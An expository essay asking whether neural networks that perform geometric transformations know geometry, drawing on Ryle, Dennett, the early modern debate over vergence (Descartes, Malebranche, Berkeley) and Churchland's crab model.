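# Whether a Neural Network That Performs a Geometric Transformation Knows Geometry, and Who Has the Knowledge

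## What it could mean for a network to know geometry

A geometric transformation is a rule that takes each point to another point, such as a rotation or a change of map coordinates. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn to turn lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, can carry out many such transformations, and a mathematician can often describe the result as geometry. Whether the network then knows any geometry is disputed. The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Yildirim and Paul credit language models, the networks behind chatbots, with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Critics think that attributing human-like knowledge to these models, even partially, is dangerous because it misleads people about the technology's limits.

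The question arises even for a very small network. This one takes in the coordinates (x, y) of a point and outputs two numbers, each a weighted sum of x and y. The weights on x and y are 0 and −1 for the first output, and 1 and 0 for the second. So (x, y) becomes (−y, x), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin. For example, (2, 1) goes to (−1, 2).

We can ask which of three candidates knows rotation: the network, a lookup table or a student. The table lists the correct answer for each of the 121 points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The network gives the same answers for those points, and it also gives (−1, 2.5) for (2.5, 1), which isn't in the table. The student can turn any point with pencil and paper, and also knows that turning preserves a point's distance from the origin and that four quarter turns bring every point back to where it began.

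### Function, method and subject matter

The small network has one layer. Larger networks have many, each feeding the next, usually with a simple nonlinear step in between. The weights stay the same for every input, while the activations, the numbers passing through the network, change with the input. A training program can set the weights automatically. It starts with arbitrary weights, runs an example through the network, measures the output's error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. For the quarter turn, two examples are enough to determine the weights: (1, 0) going to (0, 1) determines the weights on x, and (0, 1) going to (−1, 0) determines those on y. The correct answer at (2.5, 1) then follows from the form of the layer, which can compute only weighted sums. An engineer chose that form, and every rotation about the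 origin has it, so the network's success on new points is weaker evidence of a general grasp than it looks.

It is easy to confuse which function a system computes, how it computes it, and what its internal states are about. A function, in the mathematical sense, is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. The table and the network compute the same function on 121 points but differ elsewhere. Their methods differ everywhere, since the table retrieves stored outputs while the network's single layer multiplies and adds. An "angle network" could instead convert (2, 1) into a distance of about 2.24 and an angle of about 26.6 degrees, add 90 to the angle, and convert back. It would match the single layer's output at every point by a different method, and one of its intermediate numbers would look very much as if it were about an angle. Even a complete account of a system's method can leave open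 what its internal states are about. A bookkeeper who swaps two balances and reverses the sign of one does exactly the same arithmetic as the single layer without doing any geometry.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding draws on a related division by the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished a system's input-output mapping, the algorithm that computes it, and the algorithm's implementation. Harding allows that explanations of a network may work only at the first and last of these levels, as a mapping and as a manipulation of numbers, with no true account in between of what the network represents. That seems about right for the single layer, which performs the quarter turn using four multiplications and has no intermediate step that could represent anything geometrical.

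In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that how a system produces its answers matters even when the answers are right. He imagined a machine that could sustain any hour-long conversation by looking up stored replies, and concluded that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. The 121-entry table fits the reply, since its behaviour is wrong at (2.5, 1), where it has no entry. Block's argument needs a table without gaps, which would take about 10³⁸ rows to cover every pair of ordinary 64-bit computer numbers. No one will build such a table, but if it would still strike us as knowing nothing about rotation, then correct output cannot be all we mean by knowledge.

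### Knowing that, knowing how, and understanding

The student's knowledge that four quarter turns restore every point is propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is so. On most accounts it requires a true belief held on good grounds, so a student who guessed right would not have it. Both belief and grounds are hard to attribute to a network. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a philosophy thesis from Vienna, notes that the tradition ties them to a subject who takes a view and can defend it with reasons. The alternative is to accept the reliability of a process in place of reasons, but Thalmann would grant a network's outputs this kind of warrant only where people have embedded the network in sound checks of its reliability. The single layer is perfectly reliable about where points go, but it has no output about how many turns restore a point.

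Know-how is the ability to do something reliably, whether or not one can state how. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that it does not reduce to the possession of truths. In his example, a clever chess player teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position. Telling him a further truth about when to apply the maxims does not solve the problem, since he must apply that truth too. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule is itself a case of knowing how, and that it is shown in performances that conform to the rule. Taken alone, this would support crediting the single layer with know-how, since it conforms to the rule for a quarter turn at every point on the plane.

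In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), however, Ryle argued that a skilled person doesn't only meet standards but also applies them, by noticing lapses, correcting them and building on what went well. He observed that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet people call neither intelligent and keep the word for whoever regulated the clock or drilled the seal. On Ryle's full account, the finished layer is closer to the clock than to a student, because it doesn't apply standards to its own work. The training program compared the layer's outputs with the right answers and adjusted the weights, but it plays no part once the weights are fixed.

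The lookup table has an even weaker claim to knowledge. Ryle distinguished the "museum-possession" of a fact from its "workshop-possession". Suppose a man can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a memorised list but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle would say that he no longer knows the distance he recites. The table likewise cannot use its entries to work out anything else. It maps (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and the answer for (2.5, 1) lies exactly halfway between those outputs, but the table has no operation for finding it. It also cannot turn (2, 1) twice, because the first turn gives a negative coordinate and the table has no entries for negative inputs.

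Snowdon, in a later address that shares Ryle's title, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questioned whether there are two types of knowledge. Ryle's chess argument also does not rule out every view on which grasping propositions distinguishes intelligent from unintelligent action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against reading him that way, and adds that his opponents beg the question if they assume inner mental representations without argument. This objection applies with some force to neural networks, where the existence of such representations is in dispute.

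Tacit knowledge is close to know-how, but it is specifically a structured internal state that produces behaviour fitting a rule its owner cannot state. A native speaker's grasp of grammar is the usual example, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Ryle thought talk of "implicit" knowledge was an evasive way of putting unspoken propositions back into skills that do not need them. Defenders of tacit knowledge need to explain how much structure the state must have, and some have offered formal conditions. Thalmann cautions that opacity alone is no sign of tacit knowledge, so engineers' inability to read a network's method off its weights does not show that the network has any.

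The student also has understanding. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) follows the epistemologists Grimm and Elgin in taking understanding to be a grasp of explanatory connections, beyond having true beliefs. A quarter turn moves the point (x, y) to (−y, x), and the student sees that this preserves distance because (−y)² + x² equals x² + y². She can apply the insight to cases nobody taught her, working out that two quarter turns reverse both signs and that three amount to one quarter turn the other way.

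*A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that competence can go a long way without comprehension. Before the 1930s, "computers" were clerks who understood the arithmetic they did. Alan Turing broke their work into steps so simple that performing them required no understanding, and showed that a machine made of such steps could do whatever the clerks could. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". He did not mean that machines could never comprehend, though critics of AI like to borrow the phrase. His earlier article, *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), says that as competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it embodies no comprehension whatever. The 2012 essay describes a processor that "sorta understands addition", and denies that any principled line marks where true comprehension begins, in machines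 or in people. If that is right, it is more useful to ask how much of what a geometry student can do a given network can also do than to ask whether the network understands geometry, yes or no.

### Testing what an internal state is about

Machine-learning engineers often call any pattern of activations a representation. On this loosest usage, a state only has to carry information to count as a representation, so a person's heart rate represents her level of excitement, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*. They also describe someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and reaches to the left for an object on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object as before. It is natural to say that they have its location wrong, but information alone provides no basis for saying so.

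A stricter notion requires an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. Harding sets similar conditions for language-processing networks: the activations carry information about a property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and misrepresentation is possible at least in principle. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last condition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so don't belong in a test for whether a state represents. That may be reasonable for a theory of how networks process text. But the condition is worth keeping when the topic is knowledge, because what one knows must be true, and a state that could not be false could hardly be true either.

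Researchers have two main tools for applying these conditions, probes and interventions. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. For the angle network, they would feed in many points, record the activations, and train the probe to report each point's angle. If the probe succeeds on new points, the activations contain information about the angle. But a powerful enough probe could compute the angle from the raw coordinates (2, 1), so its success does not show that the network has worked anything out. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), standard probing supplies evidence only that information is present. Showing that a model uses that information requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's internal state.

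In the angle network, a researcher could add 30 to the intermediate value of 26.6 and change nothing else. If the network uses that number as an angle, the output should move from (−1, 2) to about (−1.87, 1.23), which is the same distance from the origin but 30 degrees further around. If the output doesn't change, the network wasn't using the angle, even though the researcher could read it. Neuroscientists use the same reasoning. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which intervening on a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's cortex changed its decisions about which way a field of dots was drifting. They add that, on most philosophical accounts, even a true and usable representation isn't enough for knowledge, which also depends on how its owner acquired it.

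### Who might have the knowledge

So far the trained network has been the main candidate for having the knowledge. For the network alone, the question is whether its weights and activations contain anything that deserves to be called geometrical knowledge, or whether they only implement a transformation, meaning that they produce the output the function assigns to each input.

The network, however, operates only on numbers. Someone or something else has to convert a position into the numbers 2 and 1, then interpret the output, −1 and 2, as a position. Without those steps, the same layer could equally be doing the bookkeeper's accounts. Perhaps, then, the knowledge belongs to the network together with its input and output steps. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room raises the same issue about language. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) describes how Searle asks the reader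 to imagine sitting inside a system and executing its program by hand, so that the system passes for a competent speaker while the person inside understands nothing. A familiar reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole room understands. For geometry, the question is whether the added parts give the numbers a subject matter or just add more machinery.

Ryle's clock example suggests that the knowledge belongs to the makers. An engineer who typed in the four weights would have known what a quarter turn was. Training makes this less clear, because the engineer may supply only examples and an error measure and have no idea what method the weights end up encoding. Dennett considers the worry that a program's intelligence is really its programmer's, and answers that Turing foresaw machines able to redesign themselves and leave their original designer far behind. Can the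 knowledge still belong to the makers if they never knew the method? If not, does it make sense to credit the training process, which has no use for the result?

A network's geometry could be a true description of its behaviour that only a theorist grasps, by looking at the matrix (0, −1; 1, 0) and recognising a rotation. Dennett describes a similar case, in which a caddis fly larva builds a food sieve with features as well reasoned as those of a lobster trap. The reasons are real, but neither the larva's brain nor natural selection represents them, and a biologist who writes them down may be the first to think of them. The test is whether the description identifies something the network uses or would fit equally well whatever happened inside it.

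The knowledge may not belong to any individual or machine alone. Thalmann calls the network an epistemic instrument and assigns the competence primarily to the social and technical practice of training, validating and correcting it. Similarly, a community of mathematicians may accept a theorem based on work that no single member has checked in full. Such a case leaves open whether the community knows something beyond what its members know, and whether it can be said to understand a result that none of them can explain.

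## The early modern dispute over whether the eyes do geometry

In the seventeenth century, people were already arguing about whether a geometrical description of human eyes corresponds to anything the eyes use. When someone looks at a near point, both eyes turn inward to aim at it, and the nearer the point, the further they turn. Vision scientists call this movement vergence. The angles of the eyes and the gap between them determine how far away the point is. Philosophers and writers on optics disagreed about whether people see distance by calculating it from these quantities, and about who does the calculation if they don't.

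### The triangle formed by two eyes and a point

Let A and B be the eyes and X a point straight ahead. Suppose the eyes are 6 cm apart and each turns inward by about 3.4 degrees to look at X. A line from X to the midpoint between the eyes cuts the triangle ABX into two right-angled triangles. In each, the side opposite X is 3 cm long and the angle at X equals the inward turn of one eye. The tangent of that angle is 3 divided by the distance, so the distance is 3 / tan 3.4°, or about 50 cm. For a point at 1 m, each eye turns inward by about 1.7 degrees.

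The vision scientists Scarfe and Hibbard (2025) use the same formula in *A Bayesian model of distance perception from ocular convergence* and note that it needs both the distance between the eyes and the angle they turn. If the eyes were 5 cm apart, an inward turn of 3.4 degrees in each eye would put the point at about 42 cm. The method also becomes much less accurate with distance. For eyes 6 cm apart, an error of a tenth of a degree in each angle changes the estimate for a point at 50 cm by about 1.5 cm. At 10 m the correct angle is only 0.17 degrees, and the same error gives an estimate of about 6 m or about 24 m.

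René Descartes, in the *Optics* (1637), translated in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*, compared the two eyes to two sticks in the hands of a blind man. Without knowing how long the sticks are, the man can tell where they meet from the distance between his hands and the angle each stick makes with the line between them, "as if by a natural geometry". If his hands are 60 cm apart and both sticks are at 45 degrees, for example, the sticks meet 30 cm in front of him. Descartes thought that we can tell where an object is in a similar way, from the distance between our eyes and the angles at the two ends of the line joining them. But he called all our methods of judging distance highly unreliable, and observed that the angles hardly vary once an object is far away.

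### Calculating the distance, or having a brain state that varies with it

The words "as if" leave open whether anyone does geometry. On one reading, the mind infers the position of the triangle's third corner from the base and two angles. The best evidence for this reading is Descartes's version for a single eye, in which the observer looks at X from one place, moves, and looks again. Descartes called the resulting perception a very simple act of the imagination, but added that it involves reasoning like that of surveyors who measure an inaccessible place from two vantage points. The study *Descartes on the Errors of the Senses* also gives reasoning a central role in his account of vision, citing his replies to critics of the *Meditations* (1641). There he wrote that we have made such inferences since childhood, so quickly and habitually that we mistake them for simple sensing.

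The philosopher Gary Hatfield reads natural geometry differently. He relies on the *Treatise on Man*, in which Descartes described a brain state that controls how far the eyes turn inward. Because the eyes turn further for nearer objects, this state varies with distance, and a law of nature links each version of it to the perception of a particular distance, without any calculation. Hatfield compares the arrangement to the geometrical compasses that Descartes designed, whose linked arms keep the right proportions however far the user opens them. The *Optics* describes another cue similarly, the eye's change of shape as it focuses. That change alters the brain in a way "ordained by nature" to make the soul perceive the distance, usually without reflection.

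Neither reading fits everything Descartes wrote, and Hatfield accepts that Descartes also appealed to unnoticed judgments. Both readings give a distance of 50 cm for eyes 6 cm apart that each turn inward by 3.4 degrees, so they agree about the function and disagree about the method. The two methods could give different distances if the gap between the eyes changed, as it does when a child grows. If the gap grew from 5 cm to 6 cm, a mind that calculated could update that premise and immediately be right about every distance. A fixed law that took eye angle straight to perceived distance would go on giving 42 cm for a point at 50 cm until something changed the law.

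Even if the mind does calculate, the result may not count as the perceiver's own knowledge. Descartes suggested in 1641 that adults may simply remember judgments they made earlier about similar things, which would make them more like the lookup table than the student. He also thought the sun looks only a foot or two wide because our senses can't register a distance of more than one or two hundred feet. As *Descartes on the Errors of the Senses* points out, the sun still looks small to people who know how large it is. Whatever process works out its apparent size doesn't use their knowledge of astronomy.

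### Malebranche's answer that God does the geometry

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest who adopted much of Descartes's theory of vision, thought that seeing depends on geometrical reasoning but that human beings don't do this reasoning. In *The Search after Truth* (1674), he attributed our experience of three-dimensional objects to "natural judgments" that supplement a flat array of colours. *'Let us imagine that God has made a miniature earth and sky'* (Chamberlain 2020) explains that the name is misleading because the perceiver doesn't make these judgments. Malebranche wrote that they occur in us independently of us, and even in spite of us, and he classed them as compound sensations that follow from the laws joining soul and body.

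Malebranche, in *Dialogues on Metaphysics and Religion* (1688), identified those laws with God's constant volitions. His spokesman Theodore explains that God gives us the sensations we would give ourselves if we had "a God-like knowledge of optics" and knew exactly what shapes the light projects onto the backs of our eyes. For example, the setting sun's image in the eye is about the same size as at noon, but the land we see in between makes the sun seem further away. Something that projects an equal image from further away must be larger, so God makes the sun look larger. Theodore's companion Aristes is amazed at the "stupidity or pride" of philosophers who think the soul does such things for itself.

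So for Malebranche, God knows the geometry but doesn't believe its conclusion that the sun is bigger at sunset. God acts as though he knew nothing about our surroundings except what he could infer from our bodily organs, and sound reasoning from this limited evidence sometimes produces a false appearance. The perceiver gets neither blame nor credit for this. On Chamberlain's account, Malebranche reserves praise for the judgments people make freely, such as deciding whether to believe what they see.

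People can still know geometry on this view, but only by thinking about it. Nolan (2012), in *Malebranche on Sensory Cognition and "Seeing As"*, explains that Malebranche placed the pure idea of extension, or spatial size and shape, in God's intellect alone, and treated sensations as states of our own minds. For Malebranche, paying attention makes God's ideas present to us. A geometer working through a proof therefore has access to the idea of extension, which a person glancing at a tree doesn't use.

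Malebranche's argument depends on the assumption that if our sensations are what a master of optics would choose, then some master of optics must be choosing them. Without that assumption, we could keep his laws and drop the volitions behind them. The result would be very close to Descartes's view as Hatfield reads it, in which a bodily state is regularly connected to a perception.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took a middle position in 1764. In a passage included in *Selections*, a set of historical extracts on vergence, he wrote that a sailor needs skill to trim a ship, but nobody needs skill to see with the eye, because "such superior wisdom has gone into its structure and workings". Reid's God designed the eye to work by itself, whereas Malebranche's God acts each time someone sees. On either view, the perceiver does not have the geometrical knowledge.

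### Berkeley's alternative

In *An Essay Towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709), George Berkeley rejected the assumption that seeing distance involves geometry. He gave three arguments in sections 12 to 15. First, people don't perceive the lines and angles used in optics, so they can't be judging distance by them. Second, the lines and angles don't exist in nature, and are a hypothesis that mathematicians introduced so that they could treat optics geometrically. Third, even if the angles were real and we could perceive them, they wouldn't explain how far away things look.

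Berkeley argued that we perceive the feeling of our eyes turning. Constant experience connects each feeling with a distance, until the feeling suggests the distance as promptly as a familiar word suggests its meaning. The Irish writer William Molyneux had said in 1692 that we perceive near distances by the turn of the eyes "or by the Angle of the Optick Axes", as if these were the same thing. Berkeley distinguished them. We can work out without experience that a nearer point makes a wider angle between the two lines of sight, but we can learn only from experience which feeling goes with which distance.

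He made the same point about the blur of objects held too close to the eye. If blur had always accompanied distant objects instead, it would now make things look far away. He thought this kind of learning was a much more believable explanation of how "brutes and children" can tell that something is approaching without working through a geometric proof.

### Whether we must notice what we use

Berkeley's argument from what we perceive depends on a principle he states in section 10, that we can't perceive anything else by means of an idea we don't perceive. If I can't see a man blush, his blushing can't show me that he is ashamed. Berkeley found it "altogether incomprehensible" that he should draw conclusions from the turn of his eyes without knowing he was doing so.

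Descartes's remarks about habitual inference had already offered a reply to Berkeley. In the nineteenth century the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz based a theory of perception on unconscious inference. He agreed with Berkeley that we learn to see distance from experience, so rejecting the principle in section 10 doesn't require bringing back an inborn geometry. *Does vision extract absolute distance from vergence?* (Linton, 2020) describes the modern version, in which the visual system processes eye-muscle signals too faint to notice, or copies of the commands that move the eyes. If that can happen, Berkeley's failure to find any angles in his own experience is little evidence that vision doesn't use them.

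Even so, Linton's own results suggest that vision may not use the angles. He put 12 people in front of a dark box and used a laser projector to show each eye a separate image. He moved the images too slowly for them to notice, making their eyes converge as they would for a point between 20 and 50 cm away. They then pointed to where a dot seemed to be. For ten of the 12, each extra centimetre of distance indicated by the vergence angle moved the pointing hand by less than a millimetre. When they could see a cereal box normally, their pointing was nearly perfect.

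The other two people did track the distance, but one complained of eye strain and the other had noticed the dot changing size as it went out of focus. The second person's success almost vanished when Linton reduced the conflict between focusing and vergence. In an experiment with 12 new people, the two whose pointing followed vergence most closely said they could feel their eyes working. Berkeley had listed both blur and the feeling of straining the eye among his cues to distance, so he seems to have been right about the people who did best, though probably wrong about everyday vision, in which Linton notes that we rarely feel such things.

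Linton didn't measure where people's eyes were pointing, and he concedes that he may have changed the angle too slowly for the visual system to respond normally. Scarfe and Hibbard say that whether people can judge distance accurately from vergence is still an open question after more than 150 years of research. They find it puzzling that many of Linton's participants gave consistent answers, which suggests that the participants were using some information.

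### Barrow's lens

Berkeley's claim that the angles wouldn't explain how things look is the easiest of the three to test, because we can compare a rule's predictions with what people see. His main example is a rule for one eye. Rays from a near point spread apart more as they enter the pupil than rays from a far point do, and writers on optics held that we judge distance by this spread. If so, parallel rays should make a point look infinitely far away.

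The mathematician Isaac Barrow had found a case that seemed to break the rule. A convex lens can bend the rays from an object so that they converge towards a focus. An eye placed between the lens and the focus receives converging rays, so by the rule the object should look further away than anything else could. But it never looks further away than it does without the lens, and as the eye moves back towards the focus, the object looks nearer and nearer until it becomes a blur. Barrow admitted that he couldn't explain this, but kept his principles. Berkeley argued that the object looks nearer because the blur increases as the eye moves back, and blur has always gone with nearness. He compared the eye to an Englishman listening to a foreigner who uses English words with the opposite meanings.

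This is a good argument against the rule about spreading rays. But Barrow's puzzle doesn't involve the angle between the two eyes, so Berkeley was wrong to think the argument refuted all judgment by lines and angles.

Exact angles in the two-eye triangle should give exact distances, but people's estimates fall short. In an experiment by Viguier and colleagues that Linton describes, people judged a disc 60 cm away to be at 50 cm, and one 80 cm away to be at 56 cm. Scarfe and Hibbard can reproduce this kind of error by assuming that the angle signal is noisy and that the visual system picks the distance most likely to have produced it. The amount of noise they need is comparable to what other researchers have measured, so the assumption is more than a way to rescue the theory. Linton's simpler explanation is that the disc took up the same amount of the visual field at every distance, which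 worked against the vergence cue.

Berkeley's account of the lens also shows that representing distance takes little geometry. The blur stands for nearness, the perceiver relies on it, and the lens makes it indicate the wrong distance. This is enough for the blur to represent distance in the strict sense, even if nothing in the perceiver stands for an angle or a triangle.

### Whether the geometry belongs only to the theorist

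Berkeley's claim that optic angles don't exist in nature is too strong if taken literally, because eyes point in definite directions that researchers can measure. But a triangle can exist between a person and an object without anything like a triangle in the person's head. An astronomer can describe a planet's orbit as an ellipse without supposing that the planet calculates it. Similarly, 3 / tan θ, where θ is the inward turn of each eye, could be a true summary of what a visual system does even if only the theorist uses geometry. This is the part of Berkeley's argument that still holds, and it doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness.

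A device could store the gap between its eyes, register their angle, and calculate distance by finding the tangent and dividing. A second device could have only a list that pairs muscle tensions with lengths of reach. A child could learn, as Berkeley described, to connect a feeling in her eyes with how far she must stretch out her arm. If all three are accurate to within a centimetre for objects between 20 and 60 cm away, the formula describes them equally well over that range. The theorist chose the formula from outside, where both the eyes and the object are visible. As with the quarter turn, the formula's fit does not show which method is used, and Scarfe and Hibbard offer their model only as an account of how an observer might estimate distance.

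Linton cites studies in which people's reaching changed when prisms changed the angle of their eyes. This is some evidence that reaching depends on vergence, or on something that accompanies it, but the list and the child would also respond to prisms. Changing a stored value for the gap between the eyes would be more informative, because only the calculating device has one. Raising it from 6 to 7 cm should lengthen every estimate by a sixth. Descartes and Berkeley could not look for such a value in a brain, but an engineer can look for one in an artificial network, such as one that turns a crab's eye angles into arm angles.

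## A crab that turns eye angles into arm angles

The philosopher Paul Churchland (1986), in *Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology*, invented a crab to show how a nervous system might turn what an animal sees into movement. The crab has two eyes that turn and one jointed arm, and it has to touch whatever both eyes are looking at. Churchland programmed a computer to draw the crab on a screen and move its arm. The crab lives on a flat surface, so two numbers can specify any position.

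The left eye is at (−4, 0) and the right eye at (4, 0). The arm begins at (0, 0), halfway between them, and consists of an upper arm and a forearm, each 7 units long. An eye's angle is the angle between its line of sight and the line through both eyes, so an eye that looks straight ahead is at 90 degrees. If the left eye is at angle α and the right eye at angle β, their lines of sight cross at the point (a, b), where

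a = −4(tan α + tan β) / (tan α − tan β)

b = −8 tan α tan β / (tan α − tan β)

Suppose the left eye is at 45 degrees and the right eye at 135. The tangents are 1 and −1, so a is 0 and b is 4, which puts the food 4 units straight ahead. The elbow has to be 7 units from both the shoulder and the food, so it lies where two circles of radius 7 cross, one centred on (0, 0) and the other on (0, 4). They cross at about (6.7, 2) and (−6.7, 2), and the crab uses the crossing on the right. The upper arm is then at about 17 degrees to the line through the eyes, and the forearm bends back by about 147 degrees from the straight position.

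The crab can't reach the food by using its eye angles as joint angles. With the upper arm at 45 degrees and the forearm bent by 135, the claw would end up near (−2, 5), more than 2 units from the food. The crab needs a rule that converts each pair of eye angles into the right pair of joint angles.

### Two maps and no trigonometry

In *Representation and high-speed computation in neural networks*, Churchland (1990) called it unrealistic to expect a nervous system to work through these equations step by step. He proposed instead two sheets of nerve fibres, one on top of the other. The lower sheet is an ordinary square grid. Each fibre running one way corresponds to an upper-arm angle, and each fibre running the other way to a forearm angle. When two crossing fibres are active together, the arm moves to that pair of angles.

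The upper sheet has one fibre for each angle of the left eye and one for each angle of the right eye, but these fibres are bent. Short vertical fibres join each crossing in the upper sheet to the nearest crossing below and carry a signal only when both upper fibres are active. When the eyes look at the food at (0, 4), the left eye's 45-degree fibre and the right eye's 135-degree fibre become active. They cross directly above the point where the 17-degree and 147-degree motor fibres cross, so the signal travels straight down and the arm moves to the food without any part of the system finding a tangent or drawing a circle.

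Churchland used the equations to plot the arm posture for every pair of eye angles, which showed how the fibres had to bend. The left eye's fibres fan out from the point above the posture in which the claw would touch the left eye, because all of that eye's lines of sight start at the eye. The right eye's fibres fan out from a different point for the same reason. Neighbouring fibres stay next to each other, but some of the distances between them grow and others shrink.

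The method's accuracy depends on how closely spaced the grid lines are. If the motor fibres were 5 degrees apart, the nearest crossing to the correct answer would be 15 and 145 degrees, and the claw would stop about 0.3 units from the food. But the method is fast. Churchland estimated that signals could cross such a system in well under 10 milliseconds in an animal the size of a crab, while his own computer took about 20 times as long to do the trigonometry. If each look activates a patch of neighbouring crossings and the arm averages the resulting signals, the crab can also lose many scattered cells and still reach, though less accurately.

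Churchland called this arrangement a "state-space sandwich" and suggested that much of the brain's layered cortex works this way. He admitted that he couldn't name any area of the cortex where anyone knew this to be true. His best biological case was an older structure in the midbrain, the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes towards a sudden movement. Researchers had worked out its sensory and motor maps, and he thought the two maps fitted the pattern.

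### What the equations describe

Churchland's computer program and his two sheets compute the same function, up to the resolution of the grids, and the equations give the right answer for both. But only the program follows the equations step by step. When food is at (0, 4), the program has to calculate those coordinates before it can find the elbow. The sheets go directly from eye angles to arm angles. They have a crossing that is active when food is at (0, 4), but nothing that gives the food's distance ahead separately.

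The sheets look rather like the lookup table for the quarter turn, because someone has worked out all the answers in advance. Unlike the table, they arrange those answers so that neighbouring crossings lead to similar postures. A system that averages over a patch can therefore produce a reasonable reach between two stored ones, which the table could not do.

A change in the gap between the eyes would reveal the difference in method, as it would for the two readings of Descartes. An engineer could correct the program by changing the stored position of the eyes, but a crab using the two sheets would keep missing until something reshaped the upper map. Growth alone need not cause errors, because if the eyes and arm grow in the same proportion, all the triangles keep their shape and the old map still works.

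The equations summarise the sheets' behaviour and also determine what shape the upper map must have. If the sheets have the wrong shape, the crab will miss. But a crab with a map of the right shape doesn't need to grasp the equations or contain them in any form. In the example, Churchland derived the shape. A real animal would have to get its map through evolution, growth or learning, none of which needs trigonometry.

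### Geometry in the cerebellum

András Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás had already proposed a geometrical theory of the cerebellum, a real brain structure that coordinates movement. In 1977, they and a colleague built a computer model of part of a frog's cerebellum. It had 8,285 Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, and 1.68 million smaller granule cells. The model led them to treat the activity of a group of cells as a vector, which lists each cell's firing rate.

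Each receiving cell adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of its connections. A group of receiving cells therefore multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, or grid of weights, as the single layer does when it performs a quarter turn.

Pellionisz and Llinás thought that the main problem in controlling movement is translating between coordinate systems, and that the connections between groups of cells solve it. When the head turns, for instance, the eyes turn the other way to keep the view steady. Three fluid-filled canals in each inner ear sense the turn, and six muscles move each eye. The same turn therefore has one description in terms of canals and another in terms of muscles, and in some species the canals are far from being at right angles to each other. The mathematics of tensors deals with quantities that stay the same while their descriptions change from one set of axes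 to another, so Pellionisz and Llinás called the connections a tensor.

In their similar account of reaching, the cerebral cortex sends a rough command, such as to touch an apple, and the cerebellum turns it into detailed instructions for the muscles. If the cerebellum fails, the rough command reaches the spinal cord unconverted and the finger overshoots or falls short, much as the crab would miss if its eye angles went straight to its joints. People with cerebellar damage do miss in this way, but doctors knew about those symptoms long before the theory, and other accounts of the cerebellum can explain them too.

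The matrix is also weak evidence for the geometry. Any cells that add up weighted inputs are multiplying a vector by a matrix, whether they are changing coordinates, filtering out noise or doing something else. One matrix also could not convert the eye angles of Churchland's crab into the correct arm angles. Suppose food moves straight away from the crab, so that the left eye goes from 30 to 45 to 60 degrees and the right eye mirrors it. The upper arm must then go from about 9 to 17 to 30 degrees. A matrix would turn equal changes in the eye angles into equal changes in the arm angle, so it could at best approximate the right adjustments near one posture. The whole transformation needs a bent map or a nonlinear network.

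The tensor theory did not become the standard view of the cerebellum either. D'Angelo (2016), in *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum*, reports that the dominant theory has instead been an account of how the cerebellum learns movements, which David Marr published in 1969 and James Albus extended two years later. Glennerster and Stazicker (2017) draw on that theory to argue that the brain can guide us through a three-dimensional scene without a three-dimensional coordinate frame, whether centred on the observer or on the world. They propose that the brain recognises sensory states by their similarity to stored ones. If they are right, a coordinate transformation may describe what a person's movements achieve without the brain carrying it out.

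### A trained network that resembles parietal cells

Churchland worked out the crab's map himself, but in 1988 David Zipser and Richard Andersen published a network whose method they had not worked out beforehand. The network had to locate a spot of light relative to the head from the spot's position on the retina and the direction of the eye. If the eye points 20 degrees to the left and the spot is 10 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, the spot is 10 degrees to the left of straight ahead. Monkeys need this kind of information to keep track of a stationary object while moving their eyes.

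One group of input units gave the spot's position on the retina, and another gave the position of the eye. Both groups fed a layer of hidden units, which fed output units that gave the spot's direction from the head. Zipser and Andersen trained the network by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. They supplied the correct outputs but did not specify how the hidden units should respond.

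Zipser recalls that the hidden layer made the network more elaborate than the task required, which is plausible because the task amounts to adding two angles. Surprisingly, the hidden units came to respond very much like cells in area 7a of the monkey's parietal cortex. Each of these cells responds to light over a large region of the retina, and the direction of the eyes changes the strength of the response. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, describe this change as planar. If we plotted a cell's response to the same retinal spot against horizontal and vertical eye position, the points would lie roughly on a tilted plane. Zipser reports that the hidden units accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area.

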